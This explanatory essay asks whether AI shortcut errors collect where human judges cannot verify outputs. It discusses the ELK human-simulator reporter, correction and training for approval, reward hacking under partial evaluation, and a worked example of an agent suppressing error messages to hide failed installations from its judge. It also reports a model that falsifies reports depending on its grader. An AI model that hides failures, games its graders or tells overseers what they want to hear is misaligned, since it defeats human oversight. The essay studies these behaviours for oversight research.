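# Do AI shortcuts fail where people are least able to check?

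## The question and how to state it precisely

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to reach right answers through a feature that usually accompanies those answers, without learning the task itself. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a program that detects grass will label most of them correctly and score much like a program that recognises cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs through a commercial image tagger to show the difference. The tagger labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

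A few photographs are weak evidence, but most of the paper concerns a larger test. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten fixed sites, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others in the same region. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures from the familiar sites and 41% of those from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

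The grass in the cow pictures is a cue, a surface feature that usually accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. Using the cue to answer is a shortcut. Competence is the ability to do the task in the intended way, and a sign of it is that answers stay right when someone removes or reverses the cue.

An ordinary test score doesn't show whether a model is competent or relying on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. As a toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated the two classes by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since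 the moons were smaller. Any of these rules would pass a test made of similar pictures. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

Language models also learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes models that tended to call two sentences contradictory whenever a word like "never" or "no" appeared. Most of those models had under a billion parameters, which is small by present standards, but the problem persists. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) documents AI agents that learn to call a software tool because a cue is present, whether or not the task needs the tool.

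### Where the shortcut fails, and who could tell

A shortcut gives the right answer in an agreement case and a wrong answer in a divergence case. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorted images in a way that shows both, using models that take pictures and text together. Suppose the shortcut is "street, therefore fire hydrant". A hydrant in a street and a room with neither are agreement cases, while a hydrant in a warehouse and a street without one are divergence cases. Llama-3.2, a model from Meta, recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual settings. It reported a hydrant seven times as often in hydrant-free streets as in random hydrant-free images.

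The 83% matters as much as the drop. A model that detected only streets would have scored close to zero on hydrants in warehouses, so this model combined the shortcut with considerable ability to recognize hydrants. The shortcut gives wrong answers in cases where it diverges from the intended task, but how often the model errs in those cases depends on how heavily it relies on the shortcut.

The other division concerns the judge, meaning the person (or the model standing in for a person) who decides whether an output is correct. A case is verifiable if that judge, with the time and tools at hand, reaches the right verdict. Verifiability is therefore never a property of the case alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The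 same people with an hour to spare could presumably have verified many answers that were out of reach in five minutes. Tools move the line too. An answer key makes a competition mathematics answer trivial to check, as Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out, and a good set of test cases does much the same for code that is tedious to read. (A judge who guesses will sometimes be right by luck, so in practice the line is one of reliability.)

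### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that shortcuts fail where people cannot check has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form says that divergence is more frequent among unverifiable cases:

P(divergence | unverifiable) > P(divergence | verifiable)

The strong form says that no divergence case is verifiable, which makes the right-hand side zero. The claim that shortcuts fail *exactly* where nobody can tell requires the strong form. The two forms differ greatly in practice, because a single visible failure can reveal the cue. If only the weak form holds, a patient checker will eventually find the cow on the beach, whereas under the strong form checking outputs will never reveal such a case.

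Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong, all because of a shortcut. The judge can verify 800 of the answers. An auditor checks all 800 but can't check the rest. The number of errors the auditor finds depends on how many of the 80 are among those 800 answers.

| Errors among the 800 verifiable | Errors among the 200 unverifiable | Accuracy found by the audit | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
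| 8 (1%) | 72 (36%) | 99% | 92% |
| 64 (8%) | 16 (8%) | 92% | 92% |
| 0 | 80 (40%) | 100% | 92% |
| 80 (10%) | 0 | 90% | 92% |

The top row satisfies the weak form. In the next row, errors are spread evenly, so the audit is accurate even though it skips a fifth of the cases. Under the strong form, the audit finds no errors even though the model makes some. In the last row, the pattern is the reverse of the claim: errors are more common in the cases the audit covers, so it makes the model look worse than it is.

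A small identity covers all four rows:

audit accuracy − true accuracy = share of cases unverifiable × (error rate among unverifiable − error rate among verifiable)

For the top row that is 0.2 × (0.36 − 0.01) = 0.07, the seven-point gap between 99% and 92%. So when all of a model's errors come from the shortcut, an audit overstates the model's accuracy exactly when the weak form holds. The size of the overstatement also depends on the share of cases that are unverifiable. If that share were 2% instead of 20%, the same error rates would produce an overstatement of 0.7 points.

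Checking only a sample makes the problem worse. If the errors are distributed as in the top row, an auditor who draws 100 of the 800 verifiable cases at random has about a one in three chance of finding no errors. That chance falls below one in a thousand if the errors are spread evenly.

### Hard to answer, hard to verify, never checked

Discussions of the claim often conflate three properties that can easily occur without one another: a question is hard to answer, an output is hard to verify, and nobody checks a case.

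A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Searching the web for an obscure fact is similar. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), one model needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer on a hard search benchmark and 18 to verify it. For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much as producing it. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that checking the answer to a specialist question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it. Checking can also be the harder task. It can take longer to fact-check an essay than to write one, and code that is quick to write may need a full security audit before anybody can call it safe.

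The claim depends on false positives, which are wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Even where difficulty makes the judge less accurate, it may not increase these errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorted problems by difficulty and found that difficulty mainly affected how often language-model verifiers accepted *correct* answers. Wrongly rejecting good work on hard problems is a nuisance, but it doesn't let shortcuts go undetected. Evidence that models fail on hard questions therefore bears on the claim only if someone has shown that the judge accepts those failures.

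Unchecked cases are different again, because a judge could settle them but never looks. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate screening. A biopsy could show whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his blood test exceeds a threshold, so there is little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer.

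This can do worse than hide errors. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on heart traces from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test of the coronary arteries. The models predicted who would then receive a stent or a bypass. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients, but 0.38 to 0.48, below chance, among patients who had not had the test.

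The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because untested patients have no coronary diagnosis and the researchers had to use serious cardiac events within 30 days instead. Still, a score below 0.5 means that the model tended to rank patients who had such events as lower risk than patients who did not. The proposed explanation is that the choice of whom to test creates a shortcut. Doctors send some patients with ordinary-looking traces for catheterisation because of symptoms or blood results that the model is not given. An ordinary trace can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, but this association disappears or reverses among untested patients. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found the same failure in a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients.

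Checking a random sample of all cases solves the problem of unchecked cases, but it doesn't help with unverifiable ones, where the judge checks the work and still gets it wrong.

### Shared and unshared cues

Whether the claim is plausible depends on who relies on the cue. A shared cue is one that both the model and the judge rely on, such as a confident tone that sways a reader and that the model has learned to produce. An unshared cue is one that only the model relies on.

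The extreme case of sharing is a model that reproduces the judge's verdict every time. T(x) is the right answer to case x, J(x) is the answer the judge would endorse, and M(x) is the model's answer.

1. The model reproduces the judge, so M(x) = J(x) for every x.
2. Hence M(x) differs from T(x) exactly when J(x) differs from T(x).
3. A case where J(x) differs from T(x) is by definition one that this judge cannot verify, so every error of the model is unverifiable.

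The strong form follows from the definitions. In the 1,000-case example, such a model would get all 200 unverifiable cases wrong, so its accuracy would be 80%, even though the audit found no errors.

The argument does not get past its first line when the model relies on a cue that the judge does not share. If the model answers by some cue C(x), its errors are the cases where C(x) differs from T(x). These errors can overlap heavily with the judge's mistakes, only as much as chance would produce, or not at all. People may therefore be able to recognize an error even when they cannot see the cue that caused it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A radiologist may never notice the token, but can still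 see from the lungs that a particular diagnosis is wrong without knowing why the model made it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) raises both worries. The first is that human feedback may teach models to write false claims that people rate highly, which involves a shared cue. The second is that a dataset may contain features that people cannot detect and that stand out to the model more than truth does. These cues are unshared, but where the resulting errors occur is a separate question.

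The first worry comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. Developers often replace the human raters with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the training signal. Such training rewards approval, which is one reason to expect shared cues.

Real models and judges fall somewhere between full imitation and independence, and it is possible to measure where. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a quantity called error consistency. It takes the share of cases on which two parties are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share that their accuracies would produce by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

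k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, the model is right on 92% of cases and the judge on 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.752. With the model's errors split 8 and 72, both are right on 792 cases and both are wrong on 72. Observed agreement is then 0.864, and k is about 0.45. If the model's errors were spread evenly, k would be exactly zero. The weak form is therefore equivalent to the claim that k between model and judge is positive.

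There is reason to expect a positive value when the judge is itself a language model. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers from two other models. It passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Shared mistakes do not prove that the models respond to the same cue, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge were wrong in the same places, but could not determine whether shared training, overly literal reading or something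 else was responsible.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for and against an answer before a human judge. In other schemes, a model writes critiques for the human rater. In the terms used here, the aim is to make unverifiable cases verifiable. These methods are still largely at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

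To test the claim, somebody must know the right answers in the cases the judge cannot verify. Researchers therefore use a judge who is weaker than the best one available. Bowman and colleagues built on a proposal called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who took no part in the process mark the result at the end. An answer key can replace the experts. Either way, every measured value of P(divergence | unverifiable) comes from cases that a stronger judge could settle, and extending the claim to cases that nobody can settle requires extrapolation.

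## Why failures might collect in the cases people cannot check

By definition, a model that reproduces its judge's verdicts makes all of its errors in cases the judge can't verify. But that doesn't explain why training would produce such a model, or why errors from other sources would fall in the same cases. Researchers have offered three reasons why failures might collect there. The labels people can supply fit more than one rule, people correct only the errors they notice, and training for approval rewards any answer people approve of, including some wrong ones.

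### Labels that fit two rules

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, made its version of the argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries it out. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, also produces a video they would rate highly.

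The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a second component, the reporter, to use that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple situations, where people know what happened, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

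Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents as true into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and answers with that.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
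| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a false camera picture | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. People can supply reliable labels only for situations like those in the first two rows.
2. In those situations the truth and the human belief coincide, so both reporters match every label and training has no reason to prefer either.
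3. The reporters differ only where the truth and the human belief differ, which is to say in cases people cannot verify.
4. If training happens to produce the human simulator, its errors are all in those cases, as in the strong form of the claim.

Training on mistaken labels would favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 2 of every 100 training cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 100 labels, while the direct translator matches 98.

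Better labels make more cases verifiable, but they do not rule out a reporter that says what the best available judge would believe. Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The operator knows which of a hundred software weaknesses the plan exploited, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer gets some labels wrong. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses still gets them right. It fails only when the system exploits something no person knows about, such as an unfamiliar effect in the camera's transistors. The builder then has AI assistants teach people more science. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates the best-informed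 person those assistants could produce, which again fits all the labels.

The first of two good replies is that the argument establishes less than the strong form of the claim. Any rule that fits every label makes all its errors outside the labelled cases, but many unlabelled cases are easy to check. The star-and-moon network that Geirhos and colleagues trained fitted its data perfectly by using position, and anybody could see that it was wrong once the shapes moved. Of all the rules that fit the labels, only one that tracks human belief makes errors only where people can't check. The argument shows that such a rule is possible, but we need another reason to expect training to find it.

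The other reply is that labels aren't the only influence on which rule a model learns. Training also tends to favour some rules over others that fit the labels equally well, and what the model already represents affects which rules are easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues themselves call honest generalization "prima facie plausible", because the predictor already has to represent the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that representation. They then look for a training preference that would reliably favour the rule that does this, the direct translator.

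Favoring simpler models is an obvious way to try to get a direct translator instead of a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the predictor's model of the world can keep growing, while a person's has a fixed size. If the predictor represents a room as a vast number of atoms, finding "diamond" among them could take a more complicated rule than imitating a person.

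Another candidate is computing time. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reconstruct what a person would infer from the video, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage disappears if the human inferences are easy in all the training cases, but Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less decisive than the others. They can't rule out that a hard enough set of training questions would make honest answers take the least computing time.

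One could also compare answers across cases. If two situations are almost identical and tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there looks suspicious. A dishonest reporter would then have to keep its answers consistent across cases, which may or may not be harder than answering truthfully. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. It also gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories a person would find consistent with the video.

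None of these counterexamples comes with an estimate of how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of a single failure. That standard is reasonable for a safety guarantee, but it gives little evidence about what ordinary training does. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes a common view among optimists, that some strategy will get capable models to report their beliefs honestly. He says he has avoided the simplest strategy because he fears the opposite outcome. The argument from labels can't settle this disagreement, since both sides accept that the labels fit both rules.

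### Corrections that stay where people made them

Even if a model's errors start out spread evenly over all cases, they could collect in the ones people cannot check, because people correct only the errors they find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is wrong in 10% of verifiable cases and 10% of unverifiable ones. Judges catch 90% of the errors in verifiable cases and 20% of those in unverifiable cases. Developers then train the model until it stops making the errors the judges caught.

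What remains depends on whether a correction changes the model's behaviour in cases nobody corrected. If it doesn't, the error rates fall to 1% and 8%. If corrections carry over fully, so that errors in unverifiable cases become as rare as errors in verifiable ones, the rates are 1% and 1%. With 800 verifiable cases and 200 unverifiable ones, as in the earlier example, the totals are:

| | Error rate, verifiable | Error rate, unverifiable | Errors in 1,000 cases |
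|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| After correction, no carry-over | 1% | 8% | 24 |
| After correction, halfway between | 1% | 4.5% | 17 |
| After correction, full carry-over | 1% | 1% | 10 |

The verifiable column is the same in the last three rows, so somebody who looks only at verifiable cases will see errors fall from 10% to 1% and can't tell which of these rows describes the model.

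Repeating the process makes the imbalance worse if nothing carries over. A second round with the same catch rates leaves errors in 0.1% of verifiable cases and 6.4% of unverifiable ones, so the ratio grows from 8 to 64. (The catch rates would probably fall, since errors that survive a round are likely to be harder to spot.) Errors have still fallen in both kinds of case, but more slowly in the unverifiable ones. The weak form of the claim is therefore true because the model has improved more where people could check.

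So the claim depends on whether correcting errors that people can check also reduces errors that they cannot. It probably often does, because a single shortcut can cause both. If a classifier uses grass to detect cows, correcting it on easily labelled beach photographs can reduce its reliance on grass everywhere, including in a blurry photograph that nobody could label. But the corrected photographs also fit the rule "use grass, except on beaches", and a classifier that learned this rule would still miss a cow in a blurry photograph of a car park. Which rule the model learns depends on the same tendency to learn some rules over others that determines whether it learns the direct translator or the human simulator.

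Correction helps even less when the model and the judge share a cue. A human simulator makes no errors that its judge can catch, so the judge has nothing to correct. The 10% starting rate in verifiable cases therefore applies to a model that uses unshared cues, or a mixture of shared and unshared ones.

Correction could also make things worse in the cases people cannot check, a possibility the table leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in pay. They modelled an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks, and showed that paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. A fixed wage that ignores measured performance can even be best, as opponents of paying teachers by test results had argued.

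In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this idea to AI agents. In their model, the quality of an output has many aspects, an evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide among them all. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation doesn't cover. For example, if two aspects matter equally and the quality of each is the square root of the effort it receives, the best division of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50. If the evaluation covers only one of them, and the evaluation and the developer's real aims influence the agent equally, the covered aspect gets twice the weight of the other and the agent divides its effort 80 and 20. Quality on the uncovered aspect then falls from about 7.1 to 4.5.

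Wang and Huang also remark that each fix for this kind of gaming tends to be followed by new gaming on an aspect nobody was monitoring. Their proof can't show that this must happen, because it assumes that effort on one aspect improves only that aspect, which excludes most carry-over between aspects. For example, the model doesn't cover an agent that learned to check its reasoning on questions with known answers and then checked it on other questions too.

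Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, researchers can't directly measure whether training on an easier task has improved it. Some people cite the fact that models trained largely on checkable problems write well as evidence of such transfer, but the paper's authors are unconvinced. They argue that direct feedback on writing is a better explanation, since people can judge writing fairly reliably. Researchers can still study transfer by training a model on easy cases and testing it on hard ones for which they have the answers.

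### Training for approval

Training for approval removes errors that judges notice, as correction does, but it can also add errors that judges like. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make more powerful systems safe. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

Their argument depends on how well people can judge different kinds of work. A crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to write down what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement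 of it is *systematically* flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding what a body of experiments implies about whether a future system is safe.

These categories don't match the division between verifiable and unverifiable cases exactly. A 300-page proof is a crisp task, but a judge with five minutes can't verify it. The word "systematically" also matters. If judges made random mistakes, their feedback would be noisy, but no particular kind of wrong answer would do well. A systematic flaw gives training something to exploit:

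1. Training on human feedback makes a model produce more of whatever judges approve of.
2. On tasks that people judge well, wrong outputs lose approval, so training removes them.
3. On hard-to-supervise tasks, some wrong outputs earn as much approval as right ones, or more. Training leaves these errors in place or makes them more common.
4. People who later review the work have much the same blind spots as the people who gave the feedback, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

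An invented example shows how this differs from correction. A model can answer a set of unverifiable questions in a careful or a confident style. Careful answers are right 90% of the time and win approval 70% of the time, while confident answers are right 80% of the time and win approval 80% of the time. Training for approval selects the confident style, which raises ratings but doubles errors from 10% to 20%. In the correction model, errors in unverifiable cases never rise above their initial 10%.

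The last step of the argument seems the weakest. It holds only to the extent that the reviewers resemble the people who gave the feedback. A statistician may immediately spot the flaws in an analysis that impressed a thousand non-specialists. Later events can also expose an error that every reviewer missed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually recovers from its mistakes this way, and cite the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most 19th-century physicists believed in until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. They worry that safety research may not get the same chance, because the event that exposes a wrong conclusion could be the release of a dangerous system.

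Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors collect in the cases people cannot check, but they don't measure whether this happens. They cite errors in current systems, including false but convincing proofs, overselling of unfinished work and cheating on tests, and say that many of these are still relatively easy to catch. They predict that such errors will become harder to catch as people give AI agents work that is harder to verify.

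*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training can tie a model's behaviour to its grader. The researchers gave an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run one of two beliefs. In one, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded that the task be finished. The late version's willingness to falsify a report or break a promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

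### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Bowkis and colleagues give their argument in words. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out a related one mathematically, for a judge whose problem is limited information. An AI agent acts on a computer, for example, and the judge sees only a log of the results. The judge forms a belief about what the agent did, estimates how good the outcome was, and compares pairs of logs. The probability of preferring log a to log b is

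P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(a) − V(b))))

where V is the value the judge expects given the log, and β says how consistently the judge picks the better-looking one. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the judge had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns how good each outcome *looks*, and trains the agent to maximise that.

The difference between how good an outcome looks and how good it is can go either way. The overestimation error is the amount by which the judge overrates an outcome, and is zero if the judge doesn't overrate it. The underestimation error is the corresponding amount for underrating. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

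- **Deceptive inflation**: the agent's behaviour has a higher average overestimation error than the best behaviour, and looks better to the judge.
- **Overjustification**: the agent's behaviour has a lower average underestimation error than the best behaviour, but is truly worse. The agent pays a real cost to avoid looking worse than it is.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author, illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see that the child is cleaning. Emmons adds that the definition of deception deliberately assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agent. An agent that learns by trial and error that some action makes people overrate it counts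 as deceptive, even if it has no model of what people believe.

The main theorem applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. If a behaviour that RLHF favours is not truly the best, and the best behaviour is not one that RLHF favours, then the agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers, which always works, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another point. The log after a hidden failure is identical to the log of an agent that installed the drivers and stopped. A judge who sees this log has to guess which happened, and the judge's suspicion is the probability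 they give to a hidden failure.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the judge's suspicion is one half. An open attempt scores 11 or −4 points, averaging 3.5, and the judge sees exactly what happened. An attempt with errors suppressed scores 11 or −5, averaging 3. But when it fails, the judge thinks the outcome is equally likely to be worth 1 (the agent stopped) or −5 (it hid a failure), and so values it at −2. The judge therefore values suppressed attempts at 4.5 on average, more than the 3.5 for open attempts, so RLHF selects suppression. The average overestimate of 1.5 points is deceptive inflation.

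In a second version, CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90%. Here it would be best to stop after the drivers.

| What the agent does | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
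| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The bold figures mark the best option in each column. In the second version, a very suspicious judge mistakes an honest stop for a probable cover-up. To avoid that suspicion, the agent openly attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, which is an example of overjustification.

The hidden failure is the kind the claim about shortcuts predicts, since the judge can't verify it from the log. In the overjustification case, however, the log shows a failed installation, and the judge correctly values it at −4 points. The judge is wrong about the better alternative, which the agent didn't take. So even when an agent only maximises how good its work looks, the judge can see some of the resulting failures.

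In this example, hiding a failure increases the agent's reward only if the judge rates a silent log above an open failure. With an extra penalty of r points for hiding, the judge's suspicion must be below 5/(5 + r), or about 83% when r is 1. The 50% suspicion in the first version is too low for an agent that always suppresses errors and never stops early. Such an agent produces a silent log only when it has failed, so a judge who knew this would have a suspicion of 100%. The judge would then rate the hidden attempt at its true value of 3 points, and RLHF would select the open one. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the incentive to hide failures disappears if the judge knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the evidence, though they call this case unrealistic.

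Developers can influence how suspicious judges are. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their feedback, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. But making judges more suspicious in every case won't solve the problem, because the second version of the example fails from too much suspicion. When the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF favor stopping. A hidden attempt produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

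Another remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge can see and what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated settings where standard RLHF had gone wrong, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, it kept suppressing errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without suppression, so the judge's feedback couldn't show whether the judge minded the suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach to cases where developers know the judge's beliefs only roughly, but some ambiguity about what the judge wants remains there too. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that such methods need either known right answers for the task or measurable beliefs, which limits their use in open-ended work.

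In the software example, a simpler solution is to let the judge check whether CUDA runs on the computer, which would easily reveal a failure that can't be verified from the log alone. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining a few evaluations based on full information, which take more resources, with many based on partial information. This wouldn't help with every kind of ignorance. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem arises whenever judges are very uncertain, including about the future. Somebody who has seen everything an AI adviser did may still approve of advice that will turn out badly.

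### Cues that arise by accident

Many shortcuts come from ordinary patterns in the data, not from the human judgement that plays a large part in the arguments so far. Cows stand on grass because they eat it, and a hospital's X-rays carry a metal token because of how that hospital takes them. Neither pattern is related to what people find hard to judge, and people can recognise a cow on a beach as easily as one in a field.

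If the accident is unrelated to what the judge finds difficult, errors will be about equally common in the cases people can check and the cases they can't, as in the evenly spread row of the earlier 1,000-question example. Both forms of the claim are then false.

Accidental cues could even produce the opposite of the claimed pattern, because a cue can be misleading mainly in easy cases. Suppose a model treats long questions as difficult and answers "it depends" to all of them. It will be clearly wrong when a long question has an obvious answer, but may do quite well when the question is contested.

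Bowkis and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the fact that AI errors can be unlike human ones. They give these "alien mistakes" as one reason that errors in AI-generated research will be hard to find, since reviewers tend to look for the mistakes people make. In their example, an agent writes a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it, but anyone who reads the file name can see the problem. A reviewer who works from a list of familiar errors may miss an unfamiliar one that is obvious to somebody who looks at the whole result. The strangeness of AI errors may therefore mean that they go unchecked for longer, but it doesn't by itself make them unverifiable.

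A more serious limit of the argument from accidents is that it describes where errors start, before people correct some of them. Suppose an accidental cue causes errors in 8% of cases, whether or not people can check them, and judges catch 90% of the errors in checkable cases and 20% of the rest. If corrections in one kind of case don't carry over to the other, the error rates after one round are 0.8% and 6.4%. Errors are then eight times as common in the cases people can't check, even though the cue had nothing to do with the judge. However, carry-over is also most plausible for accidental cues, because the judge's corrections are evidence that the cue is unreliable, and a judge who relied on the same cue would never make those corrections.

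## Tests built from small edits and easy questions

A single wrong answer refutes the strong form of the claim if a shortcut produced it and an ordinary reader can see the mistake. Researchers have found many such answers, often by changing a few words in an existing test question so that the right answer changes but the suspected cue stays. A model that relies on the cue gives the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

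### How a contrast set works

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied this method to ten standard tests of language understanding. A contrast set contains one test item and a few edited versions of it, most with a different right answer. In one set, the model has to say whether a sentence correctly describes a photograph. The original sentence says that two similar chow dogs are facing each other, which is true. Changing the sentence to mention cats or three dogs, or replacing the photograph, makes it false.

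Editing a sentence can reveal a shortcut in a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence fit together. Gardner and colleagues gave a parser the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and an edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency". In each, the parser has to decide which earlier word the "with" phrase belongs to.

1. In the original, the phrase belongs to "talks", because the talks are with the commanders.
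2. In the edit, it belongs to "demanded", because the urgency describes how they demanded.
3. The words "demanded talks with" are the same in both. A parser that goes by those words attaches the phrase to the same place each time, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong.

A fluent reader can tell what both sentences mean without any training in grammar, so the parser's mistake is verifiable.

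Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model answers the original and every edited version correctly. A model that gets the original and two edits right but misses a third scores zero for that set. The measure is strict because a shortcut can easily get some items in a set right, but should fail on at least one if the edits reverse the cue.

Language researchers who knew the tests well, and in most cases had created them, wrote nearly 5,900 edits. They didn't look at a model's answers while they worked, because that would have biased the edits toward that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, but those for the parser took about 15.

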